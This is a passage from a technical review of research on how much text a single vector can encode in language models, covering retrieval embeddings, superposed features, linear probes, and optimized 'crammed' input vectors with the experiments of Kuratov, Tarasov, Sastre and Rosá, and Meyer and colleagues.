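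S and colleagues also found that correct documents get lost as a collection grows, which fits Promptriever's drop from 54.3% to 3.0%. In their toy model with one vector per document, the chance that a wrong document outscores a correct one shrinks exponentially with the vector's width divided by the length of the list. With several vectors per document, the divisor is only the logarithm of that length, so a long list produces far fewer accidental matches.

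To test document vectors separately from the model that encodes the queries, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, kept the document vectors fixed and optimized a vector for each query on 20 datasets, including LIMIT. The optimized query vectors reached over 95% recall on nearly all of the datasets, even with document vectors of only 768 numbers. Trained query encoders rarely exceeded 50%. A fine-tuned Qwen3 model with vectors of 2,560 numbers had 6.8% recall on held-out LIMIT queries, although it had learned the training queries perfectly and had seen every correct document.

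This shows that suitable query vectors exist, but not that the document vectors contain much information about their texts. Random vectors would pass the same test on LIMIT. In 768 dimensions, two random vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the sum of any two document vectors is a query that retrieves exactly those two. The hard part is computing a suitable query vector from the words "Who likes quokkas?" without using the answer.

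Vector width matters for some kinds of relevance. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) constructed a family of queries and documents for which single vectors must be exponentially large, while several vectors per text need only polynomial storage. Fine-tuning improved single-vector models only slightly on their ANDOR benchmark.

These results all concern collections of vectors under one kind of readout, and none limits how much text one vector can store. For example, a LIMIT document lists 48 attributes chosen from 1,850. There are about 2³¹⁷ ways to make that choice, so the whole list can be recorded in about 317 bits, which could fit in twenty of the 4,096 16-bit numbers in a Promptriever vector.

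### Features in superposition

Giving every attribute its own entry works for 1,850 attributes but not for the far larger number of things a text can be about. Many researchers think that language models fit them in by using directions instead of single entries. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a hidden state h is a weighted sum of directions, one for each feature of the text:

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m

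A feature might be that the text mentions dogs or is a question. Feature i has direction aᵢ and strength zᵢ, which is zero when the feature is absent. When there are more features than numbers in the state, researchers say the features are in superposition.

A 4,096-dimensional state can hold only 4,096 exactly perpendicular directions, but it can hold far more that are nearly perpendicular. Two random directions typically have a dot product of about 1/√4,096, or 1/64, in size. This overlap adds little error to a dot-product readout if only a few features are active at once. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) includes this condition in its formal statement of the hypothesis, with at most K features active in any text.

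Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, gives an estimate of how many features can be active. If k of m features are active and the directions are random, a decoder can typically recover them all when

d ≈ 2k ln(m/k)

Among all sets of strengths that reproduce the state exactly, the decoder picks the one with the smallest total size. For d = 4,096 and m = 100,000 possible features, the formula gives k ≈ 365, since 2 × 365 × ln(274) is about 4,100. With a million possible features, k falls only to about 247.

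Specifying which 365 of 100,000 features are active takes about 3,500 bits, roughly 5% of the 65,536 bits in the state. The features' strengths carry more information, but only if they are precise enough for the decoder to use.

### What linear readout costs

The decoder in this estimate has to solve for all the features together. A linear probe takes a single dot product with its own vector bᵢ, which gives

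bᵢ · h = zᵢ(bᵢ · aᵢ) + the sum of zⱼ(bᵢ · aⱼ) over all other features j

The first term is the feature the probe is meant to read, and the rest is interference. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved bounds on the width needed to keep the interference below a fixed error for every combination of k active features. A width proportional to k² log m is enough, and a width proportional to (k²/log k)·log(m/k) is necessary. The required width therefore grows almost as fast as k², while for an arbitrary decoder it grows roughly in proportion to k.

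The proof of the lower bound starts from a table of every probe's response to every feature. The table's rank is at most d, and each probe must respond with about 1 to its own feature. A table with such low rank must also contain large responses to other features. Garg and colleagues show that at least one probe has enough of these for k features to all push its score in the same direction. Adding a bias and an activation function to the probe barely helps.

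Their bounds leave out the constants, but random directions give a sense of scale. Suppose the probe for each feature is the feature's own direction, active features have a strength of at most 1, and the error must stay below 0.5. Among 100,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the largest overlap is about 0.1. Five other active features can therefore add at most about 0.5 of error to a probe's reading, but six might add more.

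Such worst cases are rare. If the k active features are chosen at random, their overlaps partly cancel, and the typical interference is √k/64. Suppose every active feature has strength 1 and a feature counts as present when its probe's score exceeds 0.5. With 56 active features, running all 100,000 probes produces about one false alarm. With 365, the typical interference is 0.3. A single probe is still right about 95% of the time, but the full set produces around 4,700 false alarms, many more than the 365 features present. The decoder from compressed sensing could still recover the correct list.

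### What a probe can recover about a passage

A probe can therefore detect whether a passage mentions, say, a dog, even when hundreds of other features are active. Using probes to list everything in the passage is much harder, because each additional probe adds another chance of a false alarm.

Encoding the exact words requires even more features. Suppose each combination of token and position, such as "dog" in second place, had its own random direction. A passage of L tokens would activate L of 128,256 × L possible features. The compressed-sensing formula becomes d ≈ 2L ln(128,256), which gives about 174 tokens for a width of 4,096, compared with about 3,860 from the counting bound for the same vector.

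Dot products could read shorter passages from this code. At each position, the reader would score all 128,256 tokens and choose the one with the highest score. For a 60-token passage, the correct token scores about 1, give or take 0.12, while the best wrong token typically scores about 0.53, so the choice is almost always correct. At 174 tokens, the best wrong score rises to about 0.9, and roughly a third of the choices are wrong.

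These figures apply to a code designed for readout, in which all features have equal strength and known directions. In a real hidden state, strengths vary, so interference can hide a weak feature, and a researcher has to learn each direction from labeled examples. Training also does little to make the model keep the exact position of each word, because that position seldom helps predict later text.

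## Packing a text into one input vector by optimization

A language model can extract far more from a vector than a set of dot products can, because it processes the vector through all its layers and uses the preceding words to predict each new one. To measure how much text a model can recover from one input vector, Kuratov and colleagues optimized a separate vector for each text, a method later papers call cramming.

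### The procedure

Suppose the text is a 500-token passage from a novel and the model is Llama-3.1-8B. Cramming then works as follows.

1. Freeze all of the model's weights.
2. Put a vector of 4,096 random numbers in front of the passage, where a token's embedding would normally go.
3. Run the model on the vector and the passage, and record the probability it gives to each correct token.
4. Compute the passage's total cross-entropy from these probabilities. This is the loss.
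5. Work out by backpropagation how a small change in each of the 4,096 numbers would affect the loss, and adjust the numbers to lower it.
6. Repeat from step 3 until the model's top choice is correct at every position, or stop after 5,000 rounds.

Normal language model training uses the same loss, but it adjusts billions of weights to fit a huge number of texts, whereas this method adjusts 4,096 numbers to fit one text. Prompt tuning, an older technique, also trains input vectors for a frozen model, but it fits them to many examples of a task.

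To decode, the experimenter gives the model the finished vector with no text after it and lets the model generate. Each vector works for only one passage, so each new passage needs its own search.

### Three ways to measure the result

Decoding capacity is the longest text length at which the model still predicts more than 99% of the tokens correctly:

L_max = the largest L for which accuracy > 0.99

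Kuratov and colleagues measured accuracy under teacher forcing, so a 1,568-token text can pass with 15 wrong tokens, even if an early error would make greedy generation diverge from the text. The next length they tested after 1,568 tokens was 2,048, so the true capacity of Llama-3.1-8B under this test could be anywhere between the two.

A model gets many tokens right without any help, especially in ordinary prose. Token gain subtracts these:

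token gain = correct tokens with the vector − correct tokens without it

Information gain is the same comparison measured in bits. It is the drop in the text's total cross-entropy, which was 20 bits in the earlier example of "The dog chased the cat". If the model's top guess is right only for the second "the" without the vector, and right for all five words with it, the token gain is 4. Token gain counts "chased" and "cat" equally, although without the vector "chased" had a cross-entropy of 7 bits and "cat" only 3.

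### Books, fan fiction and random words

For each text length, Kuratov and colleagues used 50 texts from PG-19, a collection of old books from Project Gutenberg, and 50 from 21 long fan-fiction stories. The stories appeared online after October 2024, too late for any of the models to have trained on them. The researchers also made nonsense texts by drawing words at random from a list of 100,000.

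The table gives decoding capacity in tokens. Pythia is a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI.

| Model | Width | Books | Fan fiction | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 80 | 80 | 65 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 96 | 96 | 72 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 160 | 192 | 139 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 512 | 512 | 316 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3,072 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 460 |
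| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 1,568 | 1,568 | 792 |

The experiment includes fan fiction to rule out memorization. Pythia's training data included PG-19, and the other models were probably trained on those books too. If a model had memorized a novel, the vector would only need to identify the right passage. But the models did just as well on the fan fiction, which was not in their training data.

Random words are a harder test, because the model can't use grammar or plot to guess the next one. A single vector could still make Llama-3.1-8B reproduce up to 792 tokens of them. Kuratov and colleagues acknowledge that this figure may slightly overstate the vector's capacity, because rare words take up several tokens and the model can often guess the rest of a word from its first piece.

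### Why cross-entropy decides what fits

Llama-3.1-8B fits about twice as many tokens of a book as of random words into one input vector, but the two amounts are nearly equal when measured in bits. The next table gives the reported average information gain in bits.

| Model | Books | Fan fiction | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 396 | 378 | 501 |
| Pythia-410M | 431 | 430 | 630 |
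| Pythia-1.4B | 793 | 777 | 1,108 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,120 | 2,214 | 2,265 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3,292 | 3,355 | 3,383 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,866 | 4,769 | 4,541 |

Kuratov and colleagues plotted each text's total cross-entropy before and after optimization, for texts from 8 tokens up to 3,072. The points followed a simple pattern. If C is the model's capacity in bits, then

H(with the vector) ≈ H(without the vector) − C, or about 0 if the text costs less than C

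Llama-3.2-1B has a capacity of a little over 2,100 bits per input vector. A 600-token story with a cross-entropy of 3 bits per token under the model has a total of 1,800 bits, so it should fit. A 400-token list of chemical names at 6 bits per token has 2,400 bits, so it shouldn't fit even though it is shorter, and about 300 bits of uncertainty would remain after optimization.

This makes sense if the vector only has to correct the model where it would otherwise predict the wrong token. The model already assigns a high probability to "time" after "once upon a", so the vector doesn't have to supply that word. Random text needs a correction at nearly every word, so it reaches the limit of what the vector can encode sooner than predictable text does.

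In some models, the capacity depends on the kind of text, which this reasoning doesn't rule out. The figures for books and fan fiction agree to within 5% in all six models in the table. For random words, the Llama models, OLMo-1B and Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B stay within 7% of their figures for books, but the Pythia models gain 26% to 46% more bits on random words than on books. Kuratov and colleagues mention this exception, and their full results show the same gap for OPT-1.3B and for all four of the Mamba models they tested, where it ranges from 27% to 50%. The rule that information gain is constant across kinds of text therefore holds well for Llama and its close relatives but only roughly for other models.

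Tarasov and colleagues ran a related test on SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model. They inserted 128 to 1,024 tokens of ordinary text from the same book between the vector and the passage the model had to reproduce. The model could read the inserted text directly, so the vector didn't have to encode it. The vector held about 360 tokens at each length, compared with 335 when there was no text in between. So the limit applies to the passage the vector has to supply, and hardly depends on how much other text the model is reading.

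### Using several vectors

The amount of text that can be encoded grows almost in proportion to the number of input vectors. Kuratov and colleagues got Pythia-160M to reproduce 2,016 tokens from 32 vectors, which together fill the model's 2,048-token context window. Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 7,168 tokens from 16 vectors, or 448 tokens per vector, somewhat fewer than the 512 it reproduced from a single vector.

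From these trends, the paper estimates, without testing it, that *The Hobbit*, about 120,000 tokens, would fit into 256 vectors with Llama-3.2-1B or 128 with Llama-3.1-8B. The 1B estimate requires 469 tokens per vector, more than that model achieved with 16 vectors, and extends the trend to 16 times as many vectors. The paper reports no multi-vector runs for the 8B model, though that estimate leaves more margin because it requires only about 940 tokens per vector.

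A separate group, Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), confirmed the linear growth over a shorter range and with a stricter test in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* They optimized between one and five vectors for each text and counted a success only if the model then generated the whole text without error. They used 20 texts for each combination of length and number of vectors. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the success rate stayed near 100% up to a certain length, then soon fell to nearly zero. The length at which half the texts succeeded grew linearly with the number of vectors, for both books and random tokens.

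Meyer and colleagues also proved an upper limit that grows linearly. If no number in a vector is larger than r, and the model can't distinguish values less than ε apart, then m vectors of width d can produce every text of length n only if

n ≤ m · d · ln(1 + 2r/ε) / ln|V|

This is the same counting bound, with 1 + 2r/ε distinguishable values per number instead of 2^b. For Llama-3.2-1B, the measured radius r was about 41 and ε was set to 1/1024, which gives a limit of roughly 1,970 tokens per vector. The experiment reached about one fourteenth of that on books. Across seven models, the limit was 8 to 20 times what the experiments achieved. A more careful estimate of which vectors the models use, and of how unevenly the tokens share that space, lowered the ratio to between 4.6 and 10.8.

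Meyer and colleagues offer their theorem, a counting argument that shows there must be a cutoff at some length, as an explanation for the sudden failures. But the observed failures begin at a small fraction of the length where the theorem applies, so they must have a cause other than a shortage of distinct vectors, either in how the model uses its input or in the search for the vector.

### Memory tokens

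Sastre and Rosá (2025) independently found the same effect in *Memory Tokens*. They added a new token to the model's vocabulary and trained only its embedding, until the model reproduced one text followed by an end-of-text marker. They tried 20 texts from each of three sets. Two sets came from a recent blog post on machine learning, cut into 100-character pieces for one set and 1,000-character pieces for the other. The third came from the Spanish-language website of an engineering faculty in Uruguay, with web links and people's names left in.

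The table gives the number of texts, out of 20, that each model reproduced perfectly.

| Model | English, about 23 tokens | English, about 213 tokens | Spanish, about 237 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (137M) | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 | 1 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17 | 7 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The 8B model reproduced everything, as well as a set of Spanish tweets that contained abusive jokes. These results extend the finding to a second language and to messier text than novels.

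The results for the smaller models are hard to reconcile with Kuratov and colleagues' paper, in which Llama-3.2-1B passed the test at 512 tokens. In Sastre and Rosá's experiments, the same model failed on 19 of 20 texts of about 213 tokens, with an average accuracy of 60%, and on a quarter of the 23-token texts. Sastre and Rosá used a much higher learning rate, which rose from 0.2 to 1.0 instead of staying at 0.01, and stopped after 3,000 steps instead of 5,000. On the longer English texts the 1B model used an average of 2,988 steps, so most searches reached the step limit. The blog post may also be harder to predict than a novel, but hardly by enough for 213 tokens of it to exceed the model's capacity of about 2,100 bits. More likely, suitable vectors existed and the search didn't find them.

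### Why do similar models differ so much?

Kuratov and colleagues found that models of about the same size differ by a factor of four in how much text one input vector can encode. The models below all have a width of 2,048.

| Model | Developer | Books | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | Meta | 128 | 116 |
| Pythia-1.4B | EleutherAI | 160 | 139 |
| OLMo-1B | Allen Institute for AI | 384 | 249 |
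| Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B | Princeton | 512 | 382 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Meta | 512 | 316 |
| Mamba-1.4B | Mamba's authors | 512 | 288 |

Mamba, which is not a transformer, carries information forward in a fixed-size state that it updates at every token, with no attention or KV cache. It still does as well on books as the best transformers in the table, so a model doesn't need attention to unpack a long text from one vector. The smallest Mamba model, with 130 million parameters, reached 99% accuracy only on texts of up to 32 tokens, but its average token gain was 65. The gain can be larger because, with the vector, the model can predict many more tokens of a longer text correctly even if its accuracy stays below 99%.

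Kuratov and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to training. The older models, OPT and Pythia, did worst, while the newer ones had more training data, more computation and better designs. The larger Pythia models were especially weak, with Pythia-2.8B holding only 128 tokens, fewer than the 1.4B version.

But part of the gap comes from the search. Kuratov and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.01 for every model. Tarasov and colleagues tried several rates with a stricter procedure, which adds a text's tokens one at a time, starting from the first, for as long as the vector can reproduce everything so far without error. A vector for Pythia-1.4B held 188 tokens on average at the lowest rate, 0.01, and 558 at 1.0. For Llama-3.1-8B the rate made no consistent difference, with 1,298 tokens at the lowest and 1,286 at the highest. Using 0.01 for every model therefore puts Pythia at a serious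 disadvantage. Tarasov and colleagues report only one rate for Llama-3.2-1B, 0.1, at which a vector held 402 tokens, fewer than the best result for Pythia-1.4B.

Meyer and colleagues' measurements even reverse the order. Their ratios work out to about 290 tokens of book text per vector for Pythia-1B and about 140 for Llama-3.2-1B. Three groups using different settings got three different rankings, so the table above is weak evidence about which models can fit more text into an input vector.

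How the vector is parameterized can matter even more than the learning rate. Tarasov and colleagues also wrote the vector as e = Wz + b, where z contains only 256 numbers and W and b expand it to full width, and optimized all three together. The model still receives a single vector, but the average capacity rose from 335 to 957 tokens in SmolLM2-1.7B and from 1,438 to 1,697 in Llama-3.1-8B. Every published capacity is therefore a lower bound that a better search may raise.

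### Depth and size

The number of layers also affects how many tokens a model can reproduce from one vector. Tarasov and colleagues cut models down to their first few layers, fine-tuned them briefly to repair the damage, and repeated the search. Llama-3.1-8B reproduced 97 tokens with one layer, 184 with two, 400 with four, and 1,438 with all 32. Qwen3-8B reproduced 625 tokens with 8 of its 36 layers, about four-fifths of the full model's total.

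They conclude that capacity rises steadily with both depth and model size. Their data support this within the Qwen3 and Llama families but not across all the models. SmolLM2-1.7B held 455 tokens with eight layers but only 335 with all 24. With four layers, it also held slightly more tokens than the much larger Llama-3.1-8B. Fine-tuning could explain some of this, since the shortened models were trained further after layers were removed and the full models were not.

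### How much of the vector's storage this uses

Llama-3.1-8B's information gain on books is about 4,870 bits, or 7.4% of the 65,536 bits in its input vector. The shares for the 1B and 3B Llama models are 6.5% and 6.7%. In all three models, each 16-bit number in the vector contributes just over one bit toward reproducing the text. The paper labels its figures as bits, but if they are in nats, the default unit in most deep-learning software, the 8B model's share would be about 11%. Tarasov and colleagues separately measured between 4,391 and 4,814 bits in the 8B model, depending on the search, which is also about 7%.

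Kuratov and colleagues themselves put the share higher, at 10% to 30% for today's models, because they count tokens. Their measure, capacity utilization, is

capacity utilization = token gain / counting bound

For Llama-3.1-8B on books, utilization is 28%, or 1,094 tokens out of a maximum of 3,862. The bound allows 17 bits for every token, but the model needs far fewer bits for most book tokens, so a vector can produce 28% of the maximum number of tokens while supplying about 7% of the bits. On random words, utilization falls to 16%.

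The paper also reports that the 8B Llama model uses its input space much better than the 3B model, and takes this as a sign that the number of parameters matters as well as the width. But the comparison assumes a width of 4,096 for both models, and Llama-3.2-3B's width is 3,072, as Sastre and Rosá list. With the correct width, the 3B model's utilization on books rises from 19% to 25%, compared with 28% for the 8B model. On random words, both models are then at about 16%.

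Kuratov and colleagues suggest that utilization could indicate how well trained a model is, because it falls from 9% to 6% as Pythia models get larger but rises from 8% to 17% as Mamba models get larger. The Pythia trend depends on the learning rate, however, which weakens this argument. At a learning rate of 0.5, Tarasov and colleagues' figures for Pythia rise from 0.2% of the vector's bits in the 160M model to 5% in the 1.4B model.

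One reason for the low shares is that many vectors can encode the same text. Kuratov and colleagues used Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B to optimize vectors for 64-token passages from government reports, starting from different random points for each passage. All of the vectors reproduced their passage perfectly, but two vectors for the same passage were often no more alike than vectors for different passages. Every straight line the researchers tested between two vectors for the same passage included points that produced reconstruction errors.

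An efficient code would give each text a single vector. If each text takes up two, the same set of vectors can encode only half as many texts, so capacity falls by one bit. Each further doubling loses another bit. Optimization from different random starting points keeps finding new vectors that encode the same text, so the loss could be very large, though nobody has counted these vectors.

### What it costs to find a vector

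Each optimization step runs the model forward over the text and then backward to compute the gradient, so 5,000 steps take 5,000 passes in each direction. Reading the text normally takes one forward pass. On an A100, a data-center GPU, Kuratov and colleagues needed about a dozen seconds for short texts in small models and 10 to 20 minutes for long texts in large ones.

The search can be quick for short texts in a large model. Sastre and Rosá's searches with Llama-3.1-8B took about 147 steps and 18 seconds for texts of 23 tokens, and about 708 steps and 117 seconds for texts of 213 tokens. The 1B model took longer overall because it needed far more steps. Tarasov and colleagues' runs, which require perfect reconstruction at every stage, took up to about 24 hours each for long texts in large models.

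Cramming takes too much computation to be a practical way to shorten prompts. Kuratov and colleagues describe it as a way to explore the limits of compression, and they claim in their abstract that such vectors "exist".

An optimizer produces these vectors by comparing the model's output with the full text at every step and adjusting the vector until the two match. The model does not produce them itself, because in normal use each input vector is one of the vocabulary's 128,256 embeddings, which can carry at most 17 bits. The vectors optimized for whole texts carry hundreds of times more.

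A model that can reproduce a text from its vector may be unable to use the vector for anything else. Sastre and Rosá tried to use the stored text for other tasks without fine-tuning the model, but did not succeed. They had hoped a model could answer questions about a document from its memory token alone, and suspect this would take further training.

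## Whether a packed vector stores the text or steers the decoder

A packed vector might hold a text's content in a form the model could use for other work, or it might only push the model through one fixed series of predictions. Tarasov and colleagues argue for the second possibility, which they call "brittle steering". In the slides for their conference talk, they write that such a vector "stores nothing the model can use".

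To test whether a packed vector stores the text or steers the decoder, researchers first needed vectors that reproduce a text without errors. The 99% criterion from the original cramming experiments doesn't guarantee that.

### How one wrong token can ruin a text

In one set of runs, Tarasov and colleagues optimized vectors for 512-token texts with Llama-3.2-1B. Teacher-forced accuracy was 99.8% for every text, or one wrong token out of 512, but greedy generation from the same vectors got only 1.5% of the tokens right. The wrong token evidently came near the start, and the model generated the rest of the text conditioned on that mistake.

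They report three different results for the 8B model on texts of 1,568 tokens. The number of wrong tokens below follows from the accuracy.

| Runs with Llama-3.1-8B | Teacher-forced accuracy | Wrong tokens per text | Greedy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of early errors | 99.07% | about 15 | 0.4% |
| Comparison across model sizes | 99.72% | about 4 | 1.3% |
| Main comparison | 99.96% | about 0.6 | 40.4% |

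The greedy results differ so much because some searches came closer than others to a perfect vector. In the test of early errors, all three Llama models ended at 99.0% or 99.1%, so the searches probably stopped soon after passing 99%. A text with about 15 errors had little chance of being generated correctly, but where the average was 0.6 errors, many texts had none.

The 40.4% is an average of successes and failures, and few texts came out 40% correct. The standard deviation is 48.6 percentage points, close to the value of about 49 that would result if 40.4% of the texts came out perfectly and the rest scored zero.

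In the test of early errors, the 8B model got both the first and the second token wrong in all 50 texts. These two errors do the most harm, but they are only a small part of 15 errors, so the paper's description of the errors as almost entirely concentrated at these two positions can't be right for the 8B model. A likely reason these positions are so hard is that the model has only the vector to go on at the first token, whereas at the 500th it also has 499 correct tokens.

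Tripling the weight of the first two tokens in the loss didn't solve the problem. The 8B model got the first token right in 72% of texts but still missed the second in 96%. Greedy accuracy rose only to 1.5%.

### Growing the text one token at a time

Tarasov and colleagues instead propose progressive cramming, which continues only once no errors remain.

1. Optimize a vector until the model's top choice for the first token is "The".
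2. Add "dog" to the target. Start from the vector just found, and optimize until the model gets both tokens right.
3. Add "chased" and continue in the same way.
4. Stop when a new token takes more than 1,000 optimization steps, or when the whole text has used 10,000.

Starting each stage from the previous vector is called a warm start. On 50 books, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 1,438 tokens (standard deviation 380), compared with 1,697 for the low-dimensional version, e = Wz + b.

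That version can still produce any full-width vector, even though z has only 256 dimensions. The search also adjusts W and b separately for each text, and b alone could equal any such vector. The gain must therefore come from an easier search rather than from a better set of vectors.

For the 8B model, the step limit mostly determines the measured boundary between texts that fit and texts that don't, though the paper presents the method as a way to find a sharp one. In a repeat of the basic setting, the searches used an average of 9,981 of their 10,000 steps and reached 1,424 tokens, so most ran out of steps before they met a token they couldn't add.

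Adding exactly one token per stage isn't essential either. SmolLM2-1.7B reached 334 tokens when each stage added one token and 367 when each added 32, which also took fewer steps in total. Doubling the target at every stage worked worse, reaching 241 to 273 tokens.

The search uses most of its steps on surprising tokens and almost none on tokens the model would have guessed anyway. Tarasov and colleagues compared the number of steps each new token needs with the token's surprisal, which is its cross-entropy without any vector. The rank correlation was 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B and between 0.44 and 0.56 in three other models, and it remained after they controlled for the token's position in the text. This agrees with Kuratov and colleagues' finding that total cross-entropy, not length, determines what fits.

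### Perfect under teacher forcing, imperfect in generation

The paper's main comparison lists 100% greedy accuracy for the progressive vectors. In principle this follows from 100% accuracy under teacher forcing. If the model's top choice is correct whenever the earlier tokens are correct, its own output should match the text throughout.

Tarasov and colleagues, however, report in an appendix that greedy generation from the finished vectors was 68.5% accurate for Llama-3.1-8B and 70.5% accurate for Pythia-1.4B.

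They trace the gap to rounding. The search accepts a token as soon as it scores even slightly higher than the runner-up. Under teacher forcing, the model processes the whole text in one pass, while in generation its input grows one token at a time. The attention software splits its sums into blocks according to input length, so the two procedures add the same numbers in different orders and round them slightly differently. When two tokens are nearly tied, that difference is enough to reverse their ranking, and one early reversal ruins the rest of the text.

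Generating with passes of the same fixed length used in training restored most of the lost tokens. Raising the numerical precision did not, presumably because the search had fitted each vector to one pattern of rounding.

Another remedy is to require the correct token's score to beat the runner-up's by at least 1. With this requirement, and with the search giving extra weight to tokens that fell short, Llama-3.1-8B generated every text perfectly, but the average length fell to 700 tokens, or 843 with the low-dimensional version. The figure of 1,438 tokens therefore applies to perfect teacher forcing, and a vector that also tolerates small changes in the arithmetic holds roughly half as much.

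### Many unrelated vectors for one text

Progressive cramming produces a vector for every length of a text, from one token up to the limit. These vectors form a path through the input space that occupies surprisingly few dimensions. Tarasov and colleagues measured this with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. For Llama-3.1-8B, about 83 of the 4,096 directions accounted for 99% of the variation along a path.

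Much of this flatness would occur by chance. Each vector is the previous one plus a small move, and even a path of random moves varies mostly along a few directions. In the paper's comparison for the 8B model, random paths with moves of the same sizes needed about 51 directions, fewer than the real paths. In models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, the real paths were slightly flatter than random ones.

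The 83 directions also don't contain everything that matters. When Tarasov and colleagues rebuilt the 8B model's vectors from their main directions, they needed considerably more than 83 for nearly perfect reconstruction. The model depends on details in the remaining 1% of the variation, and omitting them again caused errors at the start of the text.

The good vectors for a text also don't all lie close together, despite the flat path. The researchers ran searches from the same starting vector with different learning rates and compared the resulting vectors when several searches reproduced the same text perfectly. In Llama-3.1-8B, these vectors were equally good, with information gains within about 1% of each other, but their directions from the starting point were about 80 degrees apart on average, where 90 would mean they were unrelated.

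The paper also reports that the vectors were 1.5 times as far from each other as from the starting point. This is weaker evidence than the angles because distance, unlike angle, depends on how far each vector moved, and the highest learning rate moved the vector 15 times as far as the lowest. Two moves in exactly the same direction, one 15 times as long as the other, would end 1.75 times their average length apart.

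These searches shared a starting point, so the solutions probably vary more than these searches show. Tarasov and colleagues leave a test with independent starting points to future work. Kuratov and colleagues used independent starting points in an earlier test, and their vectors for the same passage often had little in common.

As the text gets longer, each good vector also has fewer good vectors near it. The researchers tested a grid of points around the vector on a flat slice through each path. The share of points with more than 90% accuracy fell about a hundredfold between the start of a text and its end.

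One experiment tested whether different texts could share a set of directions. It trained a single W and b for 50 books together on SmolLM2-1.7B, with a separate z for each book. This reached 742 tokens per book, compared with 957 when every book had its own W and b. When W and b were then frozen and only z was optimized for 50 new books, the average fell to 8.7 tokens.

The paper concludes that the useful directions are specific to each text. But part of the drop comes from having fewer numbers to adjust, since freezing W and b leaves only 256. At the rate of about 0.6 bits per number that this model achieves with a full vector, those would supply about 150 bits, or around 40 tokens. The actual figure was 36 bits, so the frozen directions were also a poor fit for new texts. The shared W contains over 500,000 numbers, enough to hold a great deal about the 50 books it was trained on.

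This result counts against another claim in the paper, that good vectors are so common that even a random 256-dimensional slice of the input space contains some. If that were true, the frozen slice should have worked for new books.

Finally, the paper follows the paths for four versions of one book excerpt. All four share their first 64 tokens, then continue with the original text, the same words shuffled, text generated by the model, or the original in lowercase. The paths coincide for those 64 tokens and then separate. Even the lowercase version takes a clearly different path, although its meaning is nearly the same. This is only one excerpt, but the result is what one would expect from a loss that rewards exact tokens and not paraphrases.

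### Answering questions with a packed vector in the context

If a packed vector encodes a text the way the model normally does, adding the vector to a prompt that already contains the text should do little harm. Tarasov and colleagues tested this on two multiple-choice benchmarks. In HellaSwag, the model is given the beginning of a short description and must choose the best of four endings. ARC-Easy consists of school science questions.

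For a HellaSwag item that begins, say, "A man kneels beside a bicycle with a flat tire," the researchers optimized a vector until the model could reproduce that sentence from it. They then gave the model the vector followed by the sentence, and checked which of the four endings it assigned the highest probability. The model didn't need the vector for this task because the input already included the sentence.

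| Model | HellaSwag, text only | HellaSwag, vector and text | ARC-Easy, text only | ARC-Easy, vector and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.9% | 40.8% | 63.5% | 43.3% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 53.6% | 37.0% | 67.3% | 56.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 44.0% | 37.6% | 53.1% | 49.1% |

Random guessing would score 25%. The scores with a vector cover only the items the model could reproduce perfectly under teacher forcing, which were more than 95% of the items for these models. Vectors from ordinary cramming lowered scores similarly, and the 8B model scored 40.0% on HellaSwag.

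The drop is large, but the paper gives no HellaSwag or ARC scores with a random vector in the same place. It does include that control for MMLU, multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, where the model has to write out its answer after seeing five solved examples. The table gives accuracy on 512 questions.

| Model | No vector | Random vector | Vector for the examples | Vector for examples and question |
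|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.2% | 62.7% | 48.1% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.1% | 59.2% | 56.1% | 0.0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 51.0% | 46.7% | 45.9% | 0.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 28.2% | 27.0% | 21.3% | 4.8% |

A vector for the five examples lowers the 8B model's score by 15 points. A random vector does little harm, so the drop isn't simply due to an input that matches no word. For SmolLM2, the vector for the examples does hardly more harm than a random one.

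As the zeros in the last column show, three of the four models produced no readable answer to any question. Tarasov and colleagues conclude that the optimized vector destroys the model's ability to generate text.

This conclusion depends on whether the prompt's ordinary text stayed in the context in this condition, which the paper doesn't make clear. If it did, the vector disabled the model. If the vector replaced the text, a score of zero would mean that the vector was working as intended, because the search had optimized it to make the model recite the prompt from its first word, and a recited exam prompt contains no answer to the last question. The random-vector condition must have included the text, because no model could score 62.7% without seeing the questions. It is therefore a fair control for the last column only if the condition in that column also included the text.

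### The layers that read the vector

To find out where the harm arises, Tarasov and colleagues used attention knockout. At chosen layers, they blocked every other position from attending to the packed vector and changed nothing else. They then measured how well Llama-3.1-8B could still reproduce the text and how well it did on HellaSwag.

Blocking a single early layer sharply reduced reconstruction accuracy but left the HellaSwag score unchanged or slightly higher. Blocking a single late layer affected neither measure.

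They then blocked progressively more layers, starting from the first. The HellaSwag score returned to its normal level after they had blocked only the first several of the 32 layers, while reconstruction broke down. When they started from the last layer instead, the score stayed low until they reached the early layers. Pythia-1.4B and SmolLM2-1.7B showed the same pattern.

Later positions take information from the vector in the first few layers, and by the late layers its effect is already in those positions' own states. This makes it unlikely that the vector does harm by drawing attention away from the words. It receives 20% to 60% of all attention in some layers, but it receives the most in late layers, where blocking attention to it makes no difference. Models also normally give a large share of their attention to the first position, whatever is there. In Llama-3.1-8B, the ordinary start-of-text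 marker gets about 71% on average, compared with 38% for a packed vector.

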